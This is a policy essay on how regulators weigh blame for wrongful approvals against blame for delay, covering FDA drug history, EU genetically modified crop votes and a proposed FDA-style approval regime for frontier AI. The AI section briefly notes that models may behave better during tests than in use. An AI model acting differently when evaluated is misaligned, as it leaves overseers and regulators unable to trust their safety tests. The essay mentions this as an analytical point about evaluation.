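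Seidman explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that under a 1938 law, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA rejected it. This default, a form of deemed approval, favoured the company, and Kelsey couldn't keep thalidomide off the market by ignoring the application. She had to keep finding the evidence inadequate and asking for more, which restarted the 60-day period.

About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which were eventually found in thousands of babies. The Washington Post made Kelsey famous in July 1962, and President Kennedy gave her the highest award for federal civil servants on August 7. Library and Archives Canada's *Frances Kelsey* names three senators who backed the award. In October, Kennedy signed a stricter drug law that Congress had been debating for years.

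An official who rightly refuses a product usually has little evidence of the harm this prevented. Frances Kelsey had such evidence because dozens of other countries had allowed thalidomide, and the birth defects it caused there were plain to see. If every regulator had refused the drug, people might have remembered her, if at all, as the official who delayed a sleeping pill. Later reviewers could also notice that the agency's most celebrated employee had become famous for refusing a drug.

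Her refusal did not protect everyone, because the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research almost without supervision. Seidman reports that about 20,000 Americans received thalidomide this way, 624 of them reportedly pregnant, and that American women who took these tablets early in pregnancy gave birth to ten babies with deformities. The 1962 law required companies to file a testing plan with the FDA before giving a new drug to people. It also ended automatic approval and required proof of effectiveness as well as safety. Applications grew much longer. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for one product in 1958 and about 72,000 for another in 1968.

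### A commissioner's complaint

The best-known statement of the over-caution argument comes from Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA from 1973 to 1976. In a 1974 speech, he complained that he could not find one case in the agency's history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug. He said that hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count, and that the message to FDA staff was clear.

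Schmidt had recent reasons to feel this way. At a Senate hearing that August, several FDA reviewers complained of pressure to approve drugs they considered unproven or unsafe, a former official recalled in an oral history for the FDA. Schmidt told FDA interviewers in 1985 that he had gone to the hearing to talk about the approval process and "got ambushed". He and his senior staff then spent weeks answering the charges, when he said they could have been approving new drugs.

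The reviewers' complaint suggests that not everyone at the agency feared approving drugs, since their managers had been pressing them to let drugs through. Schmidt, a cardiologist, thought the managers had a point, because the heart drug division had approved nothing for years. He had also agreed to transfer some of that division's staff, including John Nestor, who became a leading witness at the hearing. Officials in the same agency therefore feared different errors, depending on whom they answered to.

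Henry Miller, a former FDA official, has described a decision driven by fear of blame. In the early 1980s he led the team reviewing human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the insulin was safe and effective but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, he told Miller, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly."

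However, Miller told this story after he had become one of the agency's fiercest critics, and the FDA did approve the insulin in 1982. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, the article in which the anecdote appears, also makes the general argument. When an approved drug kills a child, reporters interview the parents, but when a child dies for want of a drug that the FDA has not yet allowed, the parents probably never learn that the drug exists. In terms of the earlier calculation, people can easily trace harm to the approver but not lost benefit.

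### Peltzman's estimate

No one could blame the FDA for the lost benefit until someone had measured it. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tried to measure it in 1973 by asking whether the 1962 law had left patients better or worse off.

Peltzman first examined the money that the law was supposed to save. If companies' exaggerated claims had led doctors to prescribe useless new drugs, demand for those drugs should have fallen as doctors learned the truth. He used prices and market shares to estimate demand for new drugs soon after launch and again four years later. For drugs launched before 1962, he found little difference between the two estimates, and he concluded that doctors had wasted little money on bad drugs before the law.

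Peltzman then found that demand for new drugs was lower after the law than before it, and that companies were introducing far fewer new chemical compounds. The Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act* cites his finding that the law had cut the annual flow of new drugs by about 60%. As Seidman summarises the results, patients saved roughly $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, lost $300–400 million because fewer drugs and less information reached them, and lost another $50 million because weaker competition raised prices. That makes a net loss of $250–350 million a year.

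Peltzman's estimate of the waste depends on doctors learning from experience. Seidman doubts that they learn much, since without a large controlled experiment a doctor can rarely tell whether a drug worked or the patient would have recovered anyway. If doctors don't learn, demand for a useless drug can stay high for years, and Peltzman's method would count that demand as proof that the drug was good.

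Other critics thought drug discovery had slowed because researchers had already found the easier drugs. William Wardell, a professor of pharmacology, partly answered them by comparing the United States with Britain, where companies could draw on the same science. He found that American patients got considerably fewer new drugs between 1962 and 1971, though British patients were better off only if the extra drugs were worth having.

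Peltzman's safety comparison is the weakest part of his analysis. He weighed the harm from an occasional disaster like thalidomide against the harm from delaying major advances, although nobody knew how often either would happen. Seidman writes that policymakers received this whole line of research very coldly.

The critics gave the problem a name, the "drug lag", and Schmidt believed that naming a problem makes people treat it as something to solve. He recalled that his predecessors had denied that the lag existed. When he asked his staff whether there was one, he noticed eyes flickering around the table. He decided to stop denying it, and the agency began to separate important new drugs from copies of existing ones so it could review the important ones sooner.

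### AIDS and the review deadlines

On October 11, 1988, AIDS activists from the group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters, and police arrested nearly 180 of them. Unlike the parents in the critics' example, these patients knew what they were dying of, which experimental drugs they wanted, and which agency was blocking access to them. In 1990 Louis Lasagna, who chaired a presidential panel on drug approval, estimated that delays in approving cancer and AIDS drugs cost thousands of lives a year.

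The FDA had already approved the first HIV drug, AZT, in 1987, and three of the first five HIV medicines went on sale in the US before any other country. In 1992 it created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign that it works, such as a shrinking tumour, and confirm the benefit later. In their article, the critics concede that AIDS was an exception, but they call the criticism mild because officials could always say they were doing their job. "Mild" seems an odd description, since a crowd outside the building was accusing officials of killing people.

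The exception seems to extend beyond AIDS. In a 2002 study of FDA review times, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that the agency approved drugs faster when the disease had wealthy patient organisations and more press coverage. Both make it easier to connect a delay with the people it hurts. This helps patients who can organise, who may not be the ones who lose most from waiting.

Also in 1992, Congress made delay much easier to trace. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their applications, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. Fortune (2026) puts the current target at six to ten months. The FDA can meet its deadline by refusing the drug or asking for more data, and a drug doesn't go on sale merely because the agency is late. But everyone in the industry knows the date, and a reviewer who misses it has to explain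 why. RealClearHealth's *FDA Dysfunction Threatens U.S. Biotech Leadership* (2026) cites a missed deadline, which the agency had blamed on a lack of resources, as evidence that the FDA was endangering America's lead in biotechnology.

### The safety record of deadline approvals

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008), Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined what happened to the drugs that reviewers approved under this pressure. They reported that approvals had bunched in the weeks before the deadlines, and they compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

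Drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the company for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later carrying a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so these estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true increase could be small or very large.

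FDA staff challenged the study in the same journal, saying that the data contained errors and that the differences were no longer statistically significant after they corrected the errors. Carpenter and his colleagues replied that the association held when they reran the analysis with corrected data. In 2012 Carpenter and another group of colleagues reported the same pattern in a further study of FDA approvals that also counted safety alerts.

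It is hard to be sure the deadlines caused the problems. Reviewers take longest over the hardest applications, so the drugs they approve just before a deadline may have been riskier all along. But the bunching of approvals before deadlines suggests that the deadlines changed when officials decided, and an official who would have asked for another month of analysis may have signed instead. Supporters of the reform point out that the share of approved drugs later withdrawn did not rise in the 1990s. Both findings could be true, because the overall rate can stay flat while failures are concentrated among rushed decisions.

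A deadline makes an official expect more blame for delay but doesn't change the evidence she has. It would improve the decisions of a reviewer who was stalling to protect herself, as Miller's supervisor seems to have been, but worsen those of a reviewer who had found something worrying in the data.

### Reputation before several audiences

Carpenter explains the FDA's behavior differently. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that the agency guards its reputation, meaning what its audiences believe about its abilities, intentions and history. Scientists want competent analysis, patients want compassion, courts and companies want fair procedure, and Congress wants protection for constituents. An action that pleases one audience may disappoint another.

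An agency's concern for its reputation explains some things that a simple fear of blame does not. Theories of blame avoidance treat credit as a minor matter, but a strong reputation gives an agency power. Companies test their drugs more carefully when they expect a tough reviewer, and judges are less likely to overrule an agency they regard as expert. Kelsey's refusal therefore greatly benefited the FDA, long after she received her own award.

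Carpenter's account also gives a legitimate reason for delay. Each month of waiting can bring more information about a drug, while an approval is hard to reverse because the FDA must admit a mistake to withdraw the drug. An agency that expects to learn more by waiting may therefore be slow even if none of its officials worry about a hearing.

Because an approval is hard to take back, officials could be too lenient once a drug is on sale. Troglitazone, a diabetes drug that could destroy the liver, left the British market in 1997 but was sold in the US until 2000. After Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, told Congress that his supervisors had pressed him not to warn the public about such drugs. He thought it was a conflict of interest for the organisation that approves drugs to control the office that monitors them. The critics' article calls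 wrongful approval "self-correcting" because the harm is visible, but these cases suggest that the correction can take years when it embarrasses the people who have to make it.

The two theories are hard to separate in practice because a damaged reputation usually includes blame. They differ most clearly over whether the audience matters. If officials feared only blame for harm, they would be equally cautious about similar risks. On Carpenter's account, they would treat a cancer drug and an allergy drug with the same risks differently, because different audiences are waiting for them.

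### How strict the FDA should be

Holding drugs for one disease to a stricter standard than drugs for another may be good policy. A lawyer at the FDA once told Seidman that if thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market. The FDA later approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy in 1998 and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in 2006, with strict rules to keep it away from pregnant women.

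Clinical trials are conventionally designed so that a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), by Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat, calculates which threshold would do the least expected harm for each disease, counting both the side effects of useless drugs and the suffering of patients who miss a good one. It takes the severity of each disease from a large study of illness and death in the United States.

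For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, the best threshold was about 24–28%, roughly ten times as permissive as the convention. For prostate cancer, which usually kills much more slowly, the best threshold was 1.2–1.5%, about half the convention and therefore stricter.

The analysis undermines any general claim that the FDA is too cautious. Critics who think the agency is too strict with drugs for desperate patients and critics who think it is too lenient with dangerous painkillers may both be right. The analysis does not show that officials actually blocked many good drugs for pancreatic cancer, because it concerns a conventional threshold and the FDA often accepts weaker evidence for deadly diseases.

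### Aducanumab

FDA officials could have rejected Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab with unusually little risk of blame. In November 2020, the agency asked 11 outside advisers whether the one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain, so officials who rejected the drug could have pointed to the vote when patients complained.

The FDA approved the drug anyway on June 7, 2021, using accelerated approval. It reasoned that aducanumab cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and that this would probably help patients. Three of the advisers resigned. Patient groups had campaigned hard for the drug, and millions of families had no treatment that slowed the disease, so refusal would have disappointed a large and visible group. The officials may also have believed that clearing amyloid would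 help patients.

As Schmidt might have expected, two committees of the House of Representatives investigated the approval. They reported in December 2022 that the FDA's dealings with Biogen had been "rife with irregularities". By then Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, had agreed to pay for the drug only in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. Medicare's decision kept the number of patients small, so the FDA's critics had fewer injuries to point to than if the drug had sold well.

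### Elevidys and Vinay Prasad

The dispute over Elevidys came closest to a direct test of which error hurts an official more. Elevidys is a gene therapy from Sarepta Therapeutics for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys muscle in boys and kills most of them as young men. Peter Marks overruled his own reviewers to approve it when he ran the FDA center for vaccines and gene therapies. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist who had criticised Marks for approving medicines on thin evidence, took over the center in May 2025.

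By July, two teenage boys had died of liver failure after treatment. The FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments, and the company refused at first but then agreed. Many parents objected because their sons were losing strength every month and might soon be too weak to benefit. Before the end of the month, the FDA let shipments resume for boys who could still walk, and Prasad left his job.

Prasad returned in less than two weeks, with the support of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and FDA Commissioner Marty Makary, according to KIOS's *Trump administration's embattled FDA vaccine chief is leaving for the second time* (2026). In November 2025 the FDA limited Elevidys to patients who can walk and added a black-box warning about liver failure. The agency thus adopted much of the caution that had seemed to lead to Prasad's departure.

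Prasad's action against Elevidys, a Duchenne drug, may not fully explain why he lost his post. Families of boys with Duchenne had reportedly taken their complaints as far as President Trump, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA's Vinay Prasad to depart agency at the end of April*. But Owermohle and Cancryn (2026), in *FDA's controversial vaccine chief will exit agency next month*, point to pressure from the activist Laura Loomer, who accused him of disdain for the president. Marks, who approved the drug, also lost his post in 2025, after a clash with Kennedy over vaccines. Neither case clearly shows how approving or restricting Elevidys affected the official's career.

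After Prasad returned, his center faced more complaints of the same kind. On February 10, 2026, it refused to review a flu vaccine from Moderna. Moderna publicized the refusal and promised to challenge it, and the FDA reversed itself within about a week, after the White House reportedly intervened. The agency then asked uniQure, which was developing a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, for another trial in which some patients would undergo sham surgery. When uniQure objected publicly, a senior official anonymously told reporters that the company had "a failed product". A congressman identified the official as Prasad, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s Prasad To Depart FDA Following Tumultuous Term as CBER Chief*.

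KIOS lists drug executives, investors and members of Congress among those who attacked him in these weeks. Schmidt could not find a committee that had investigated a refusal, but legislators now complained about refusals openly. They had also done so in the 2000s, when senators held up a nominee for commissioner because the FDA would not let pharmacies sell emergency contraception without a prescription. Investors can react even faster than legislators. BioSpace reports that a fund tracking biotechnology shares fell more than 5% when the FDA appointed Prasad, before he had refused anything.

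Prasad left for good at the end of April 2026. Makary said that Prasad had always planned to return to his university after a year, and the FDA had been investigating complaints about how he treated staff, so his refusals may not be why he left.

Turnover continued in the summer, when the head of the office that reviews gene therapies stepped down (Gardner, 2026, *Top FDA gene and cell therapy regulator to step down*). In September, the drug and biologics centers got permanent heads, which *FDA gains ‘continuity’ as Mikhail, Davis named permanent CBER, CDER leaders* (Jensen, 2026) described as a relief after almost two years of upheaval. The agency still had no permanent commissioner. On December 1, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported that some analysts expected it to go without one for the rest of Trump's term.

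High turnover gives officials less reason to fear side effects that appear slowly, and the administration has also been rewarding speed. Fortune reported on cash bonuses for faster reviews. A voucher program introduced in 2025 could cut some reviews from ten months to one, according to Bloomberg Law. Janet Woodcock, a former senior FDA official, warned that the vouchers would burden review staff and probably harm other applications.

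### An FDA for frontier models

Several politicians and AI researchers have proposed an FDA-style approval agency for AI. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined whether the comparison holds. They describe the FDA's system as combining the power to make a company test its product with the power to block the sale based on the results. A company with more products on the way also has a reason to behave well, because it will soon need the same regulator's approval again. This incentive could work for AI developers, who release new models every few months.

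Much of the rest of the comparison with drugs fits AI models badly. A drug is a fixed molecule, so the FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients, knowing that they all took the same thing. Customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, which may make it more dangerous than the version the official approved. If the altered model does harm, the official can say that she never approved it, and an investigator would have to separate the effects of the original model from those of the changes.

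Drug reviewers also know roughly what to look for. Liver damage is a common side effect, and toxicologists have measures for it and data on how often it occurs. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for frontier models or can give a meaningful probability for some of the worst ones. Testers can try to provoke dangerous behavior, but they mostly try what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, in which regulators did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Models may also behave better during tests than in use.

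This uncertainty would make it easier for an official to claim that nobody foresaw the harm, but she would have no accepted standard by which to show that her tests had been good enough.

Harm from an approved drug is also easier to find than harm from an AI model, because doctors prescribe the drug, insurers keep records and the FDA collects reports of side effects. This system still has large gaps. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. AI has few of these institutions so far. A developer that runs its model on its own computers may keep logs that identify an attacker, but nobody keeps such logs for a model whose weights anyone can download.

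Carpenter and Ezell consider the greatest obstacles to FDA-style approval to be enforcement and the lack of established measures of catastrophic risk. They don't regard either as permanent, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop. They also warn that a regulator can't safely learn by trial and error if a mistake could be catastrophic.

Lost benefits, however, would probably be easier to trace for AI than for most drugs. A patient rarely knows about a medicine that the FDA is still reviewing, but a developer can tell millions of users that officials are holding back the next version, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. If harm is harder to trace to an approval and delay is easier to notice, the asymmetry that Schmidt complained about could disappear or reverse. If it reversed, approvers would tend to be too permissive.

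Officials who approve AI models would also face demands to count a model's national advantage in its favour. Sachs, Price and Zettler (2024) considered a similar question for medicines in *Rethinking Innovation at FDA* and concluded that the FDA should not separately weigh innovation when it decides whether a product is safe and effective. They added that policymakers who want the agency to consider innovation in its other work should give it the structure and expertise to do so. Without such limits, an official could justify approving almost any AI model by pointing to a foreign competitor.

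An official who refuses a dangerous AI model might not be vindicated as Kelsey was. Thalidomide injured children in the countries where mothers could get it and largely spared the United States, so Americans could see what her decision had prevented. Carpenter and Ezell expect harm from AI to spread across borders much more easily. If another country released the model and an attacker used it against American hospitals, the official would have been right about the danger but could not point to a population that her refusal had protected.

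## Genetically modified crops and shared decisions in the European Union

In the United States, the FDA alone decides whether a company may sell a new drug. The European Union (EU) divides responsibility for genetically modified crops, which are plants whose DNA scientists have altered, for example to make them resist insects. Member governments vote on each application, and if they can't agree, the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides. Modified food and animal feed have reached the European market this way for years, and any government that abstained can say it never approved them.

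### From the application to the decision

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), an EU agency, reviews the company's safety data and gives an opinion on the risks, but it cannot approve or ban anything. The Commission then drafts a decision and puts it to a committee of officials from the member states. Governments use this procedure, known as comitology, to supervise the Commission when it fills in the details of EU laws.

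The committee votes by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the Commission must adopt a draft if a qualified majority supports it and can't adopt it if a qualified majority opposes it. Any other result counts as "no opinion".

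When a vote on a matter of health or safety ends in "no opinion", the Commission has to take the draft to an appeal committee. More senior representatives of the same governments then have two months to vote again. If that vote also ends in "no opinion", the Commission may adopt the draft without the governments' support.

The Commission has less freedom than the word "may" suggests. A company that applies for authorisation has a right to an answer within a reasonable time, so the Commission can't put off the decision indefinitely. It could refuse the product, but if EFSA had found no safety problem, the Commission would have to explain why it disagreed with the EU's own scientists, and the company could challenge that explanation in court. Before 2011 the Commission had even less choice, because a deadlock among the governments obliged it to adopt its draft.

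### What an abstention does

Suppose that 14 governments vote for a modified maize, 7 vote against it and 6 abstain.

| Vote | States | Share of all states | Share of EU population | Share of states voting yes or no | Share of their population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 14 | 51.9% | 54% | 66.7% | 67.5% |
| No | 7 | 25.9% | 26% | 33.3% | 32.5% |
| Abstain | 6 | 22.2% | 20% | | |

Twice as many governments support the maize as oppose it, but they fall short of the 55% of all states and 65% of the population needed for a qualified majority. The opponents fall much further short, so the vote produces no opinion. If the EU left out the abstaining governments, the maize would pass with 66.7% of the remaining states and 67.5% of their population.

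An abstention therefore makes it harder for either side to reach a majority. If the six governments had voted for the maize, its supporters would have had 20 states and 74% of the population, and the Commission would have been obliged to approve it. Six votes against would have given the opponents 13 states and 46%, which would still have produced no opinion. So a government that wants the maize approved can abstain if it expects the Commission to approve it afterwards.

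Abstaining is also convenient at home. Environmental groups may attack an agriculture minister for voting yes, and livestock farmers may attack her for blocking the imported feed they rely on. If she abstains, she can tell the environmental groups that she didn't support the product and the farmers that she didn't oppose it. When the product is approved, she can say that the decision came from Brussels. The committees' rules keep each government's vote confidential, so the Commission publishes only the totals.

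Voting no can be almost as safe politically. A minister who is sure that the no side will fall short of a qualified majority can please opponents of genetically modified food without depriving farmers of feed.

### The record

Deadlock is rare in comitology as a whole. In 2015 the committees delivered 1,726 opinions, of which 36 were "no opinion" and two were negative. But according to the same European Commission document, the governments had never reached a qualified majority for or against a draft authorisation of modified crops, food or feed.

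The appeal committee was supposed to break such deadlocks by raising them to a more political level. Between 2011 and 2015, it again reached no opinion in 36 of its 40 cases. The European Commission's *Working of committees in 2023* (2024) reports that the appeal committee considered 22 drafts that year, 21 of them from the department for health and food safety. It reached no opinion on any of them, and the Commission adopted all 22.

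Governments also could not agree in June 2016 on whether to extend the approval of glyphosate, a very widely used weedkiller, so the Commission extended it for a limited time while the EU's chemicals agency prepared an opinion, EUbusiness reported.

In November 2017, the governments reached a qualified majority to renew glyphosate's approval for five years, after Germany moved from abstaining to voting yes. The German agriculture minister, Christian Schmidt, had cast that vote over the environment minister's objections, and Chancellor Angela Merkel publicly rebuked him. In 2023, both committees again delivered no opinion, with Germany among the countries abstaining, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years on its own authority. Schmidt's experience gives other ministers a reason to prefer abstention, though Merkel rebuked him for ignoring the government's agreed position, not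 for supporting glyphosate.

### Juncker's complaint and the failed reform

Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president from 2014 to 2019, wanted to stop governments from leaving these decisions to the Commission. In a speech on September 14, 2016, he objected that the Commission was forced to decide whether to ban glyphosate when countries could not, and said this was "not democracy" (European Commission, 2016).

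Juncker had raised the problem before. Greenpeace's *Commission revises EU decision making rules in move to avoid blame* reports that in 2014 he promised new rules for modified crops, saying he did not want the Commission to be able to decide without encouragement from a majority of member states. That would have reversed the default, since a deadlock would have kept a product off the market. In April 2015 he made the milder proposal of letting each country ban its own imports of modified food and feed.

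In February 2017, the Commission proposed four changes to the appeal committee. The main one was to calculate the majority without governments that abstained or stayed away, provided that more than half of the member states voted. The Commission would also publish how each government had voted. If the committee gave no opinion, the Commission could call another meeting at which ministers would vote in person, or ask the Council, where national ministers meet to make EU law, for non-binding advice.

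The new count would have made abstaining riskier. In the maize example, a government that disliked the maize but abstained would have helped it pass. But the change could not have settled a real disagreement. If 10 states with 40% of the population had voted yes, 11 states with another 40% had voted no and the rest had abstained, the yes side would have had 47.6% of the voting states and half of their population, and the Commission would still have been left to decide.

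Commentators disagreed about the Commission's motives. *No More Blame Game* (Verfassungsblog, 2017) argued that the Commission was right to refuse sole blame for unpopular decisions that member states had helped to make. *The Proposal to Reform Comitology is Dead. Long Live Comitology!* (European Law Blog, 2025) argued that the Commission's proposal, including its plan to publish the votes, had more to do with shifting political blame than with democracy.

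Governments were leaving the Commission to make decisions that they had the power to make themselves. But the Commission shared responsibility, because it had written each draft authorisation and could have drafted a refusal instead. The proposed reform would have left the final decision with the Commission while making public which governments had agreed.

In *Comitology Reform 2017*, a paper for the think tank cep, Pötzsch supported publishing the votes because it would make each country's responsibility clear, but rejected the extra meeting of ministers as a needless delay. The Council's lawyers objected to asking the Council for advice, arguing that the EU treaties make the member states individually, not the Council, responsible for supervising the Commission in these matters.

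The European Parliament amended the proposed voting reform in December 2020 by 429 votes to 85, with 182 abstentions, and sent it to negotiations with the Council, according to its *Mechanisms for control by Member States* (2020). The negotiations made no progress, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), published that October, lists both the voting reform and the 2015 plan for national bans on modified food and feed as withdrawn.

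Governments had an incentive to block the reform to keep their votes secret, but the deadlock doesn't show which provision they minded most. The Council also had a legal objection to another part of the proposal, and the Parliament was demanding a larger role for itself.

The Commission was also inconsistent about openness. It had asked legislators for the power to publish governments' votes in the cases most awkward for it, but while that proposal was pending, it refused requests for documents that showed how individual governments had voted or what positions they had taken in committees. The EU's General Court ruled against such refusals in 2022 and 2023, and the Commission appealed both times. It could say that it was applying the existing confidentiality rules.

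### National bans on growing modified crops

An EU directive that took effect in 2015 lets a country restrict or ban the growing of a modified crop on its own territory, even when the EU has authorised the crop. The government can cite reasons such as farm policy or land use, so it doesn't have to dispute EFSA's findings on safety. The directive doesn't apply to imports.

More than half of the member states used the new power within months. Ministers who had avoided responsibility for a decision in Brussels were willing to take it at home, where a ban was often popular. They seem to have avoided responsibility only for decisions that would anger somebody important to them.

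In January 2017 the committee voted on three applications for cultivation, and all three votes still ended in no opinion. One might have expected the votes to be easier by then, because a government that didn't want modified maize in its own fields could ban it there and let farmers in Spain, for example, plant what they liked.

Fear of blame could explain why governments that had banned a crop at home kept opposing its authorisation, because a minister from one of them would have looked foolish voting to approve it for everyone else. The governments may also have believed that the crop harmed the environment wherever farmers grew it. A government with that belief would have been right to keep opposing authorisation, because a national ban does not stop farmers in neighbouring countries from growing the crop.

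### Sincere disagreement and domestic opinion

A government might abstain, or vote no, for reasons other than blame.

Governments may disagree about the risks. EFSA can estimate how likely a crop is to harm other insects, but it can't say how much harm is acceptable, or whether small farmers should have to depend on a few seed companies. If such disagreement fully explained the deadlocks, most governments would vote yes or no and the two sides would block each other. But the Commission blamed the deadlocks partly on a significant number of abstentions and absences. Sincere opposition explains these less well, because a minister who is convinced that a crop is dangerous has reason to vote against it.

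Some governments abstain because their members can't agree, which can happen even when none of them fears the voters. Germany commonly abstains in EU votes when its coalition partners disagree. Abstaining may even be the honest choice for a government that has no position. Schmidt's vote in 2017 was a scandal because he broke with this practice.

Domestic opinion is harder to separate from blame avoidance as a motive. A government that votes against genetically modified food because its citizens don't want it is doing what democracies are supposed to do, and it also escapes blame. The two motives can be distinguished only when the government hides its vote. A government following public opinion would have no reason to conceal a no vote, and would probably boast about it. A secret abstention that pleases neither voters nor farmers looks much more like an attempt to avoid blame.

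A better test would compare each government's votes with opinion polls and check whether governments abstain more often when their own vote would decide the outcome. The votes are confidential, which makes this difficult for both researchers and voters. For now, the best evidence for blame avoidance is that governments openly ban crops at home but abstain or deadlock in Brussels. The procedure alone doesn't cause the deadlock, since the same committees nearly always reach a decision when there is little public attention.

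### Whether delegation shifts blame or blurs it

A government that leaves a decision to the Commission may hope that people will blame the Commission instead, or be too confused to blame anyone. Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues (2023), in *Blame shifting and blame obfuscation*, tested whether either happens. They expected that blame would shift to a body that governments don't control, and that there would be less criticism overall if governments used an outside party, such as a foreign state, that journalists and opposition politicians watch less closely.

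The researchers compared newspaper coverage before and after two changes in who carried out an EU policy. They used two newspapers each from Germany, France and Austria, plus the Guardian, and looked at the 12 months after each arrangement began. In 348 articles they found 424 statements that held a named government or other body responsible for a disputed policy.

The first change concerned rescues of indebted countries in the euro crisis. In 2010, governments set up rescue funds that they largely controlled. In 2012 the European Central Bank, which is independent of them, took on a much larger role by promising to buy indebted countries' bonds. The share of critical statements aimed at member states fell from 62% to 34%, while the share aimed at the central bank rose from 8% to 43%. The total number of critical statements fell from 112 to 89, a difference that could be due to chance.

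The second change concerned migrants crossing the Mediterranean. The EU first relied on Frontex, its own border agency, and later supported the Libyan coast guard. Critical statements fell from 164 to 59. Member states' share of them fell only slightly, from 38% to 31%, but governments received much less criticism because the total was lower. Newspapers kept reporting the migrants' suffering but increasingly treated it as outside the EU's responsibility.

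Both crises were easing during the second period, which could have reduced criticism regardless of who was in charge. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues reply that easing should have affected both cases similarly, but blame shifted in one and faded in the other. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because newspapers can lose interest in one crisis faster than in another. The sample also left out Greek and Italian newspapers, whose readers had the most at stake.

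In *European Blame Games*, Heinkelmann-Wild, Rittberger and colleagues widen the question to ten cases of failed EU policies. The book argues that blame tends to fall on those who are responsible, because politicians lose credibility if they accuse the wrong people. Scholars had often assumed that the EU's complexity makes it impossible to blame anyone in particular, and Christopher Hood called the EU the "non plus ultra for blame avoidance architecture". When a single government blocks a policy, that government usually gets the blame. When EU institutions and governments make a policy together, critics blame whoever carries it out, and blame scatters only if they carry it out together too.

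None of the ten cases is about approving a product. If the argument also applies to approvals, the Commission should get most of the blame for a modified crop or a weedkiller, since its name is on the authorisation. This is roughly what Juncker complained of. The theory also suggests why a government might avoid being seen as the one that blocked a product. A drawback of secret votes, on this theory, is that critics can't identify the responsible governments without learning how they voted.

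Officials can also be blamed for providing too little. The book mentions that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the European public blamed the Commission for failing to buy enough vaccine. People knew that they were still waiting and which institution had done the buying. Very few people have a similar grievance when a modified maize is never grown in Europe.

### Decisions that stall and approvals that nobody owns

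A deadlock among governments can lead to two quite different results, one of which is that the decision stalls. The American seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred applied to have a modified maize authorised for cultivation. After a committee vote ended in no opinion, the Commission did not take the application further, and in 2013 the General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. Pioneer couldn't sell the maize to farmers, but because nobody had refused it, there were no reasons for the company to dispute, and it could only sue over the delay.

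A product can be authorised in the European Union even though member governments never reached the required majority to approve it. This has happened with genetically modified food and feed, and with glyphosate in 2023. If such a product proved harmful, the governments could say that they never supported it. The Commission could say that the law required it to decide and that the scientists had found no reason to refuse, and the European Food Safety Authority could say that it only gives advice.

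A stalled decision may keep a good product from people, and an approval that nobody takes responsibility for may let a bad one through, perhaps with nobody keen to look for harm afterwards. Fixing one problem can make the other worse. A firm deadline would have helped Pioneer, but it also lets governments count on somebody else deciding if they don't. Publishing votes makes governments answerable, but it may make ministers even more reluctant to choose.

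The same problem would arise if several government departments had to vote on a frontier model. An abstention would favour release if the model could be released unless a majority objected, and would favour blocking it if release needed a majority in favour. Departments that wanted to avoid blame would soon learn which effect abstaining had, and those that liked the result would not need to vote for it.

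## Aircraft, nuclear and merger regulators under pressure not to hold industry back

A European government can abstain and leave an unpopular approval to the Commission. A regulator that decides in its own name cannot pass the decision on, and when the applicant is one of the country's most important companies, refusing may be riskier for the regulator than approving. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether airliners are safe to fly in the United States, approved a Boeing aircraft whose crashes killed 346 people. The US and British governments, which wanted regulators to stop slowing the economy, removed senior figures at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. These cases can test whether officials ever fear harming industry more than they fear wrongly approving something.

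### Boeing, Airbus and the 2017 approval

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient short-haul jet from its European rival Airbus. The MAX was an update of a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Airlines save money if their pilots can move to a new model without much retraining, so Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like earlier 737s. Its larger engines made that difficult, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on one of two sensors on the outside of the aircraft, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

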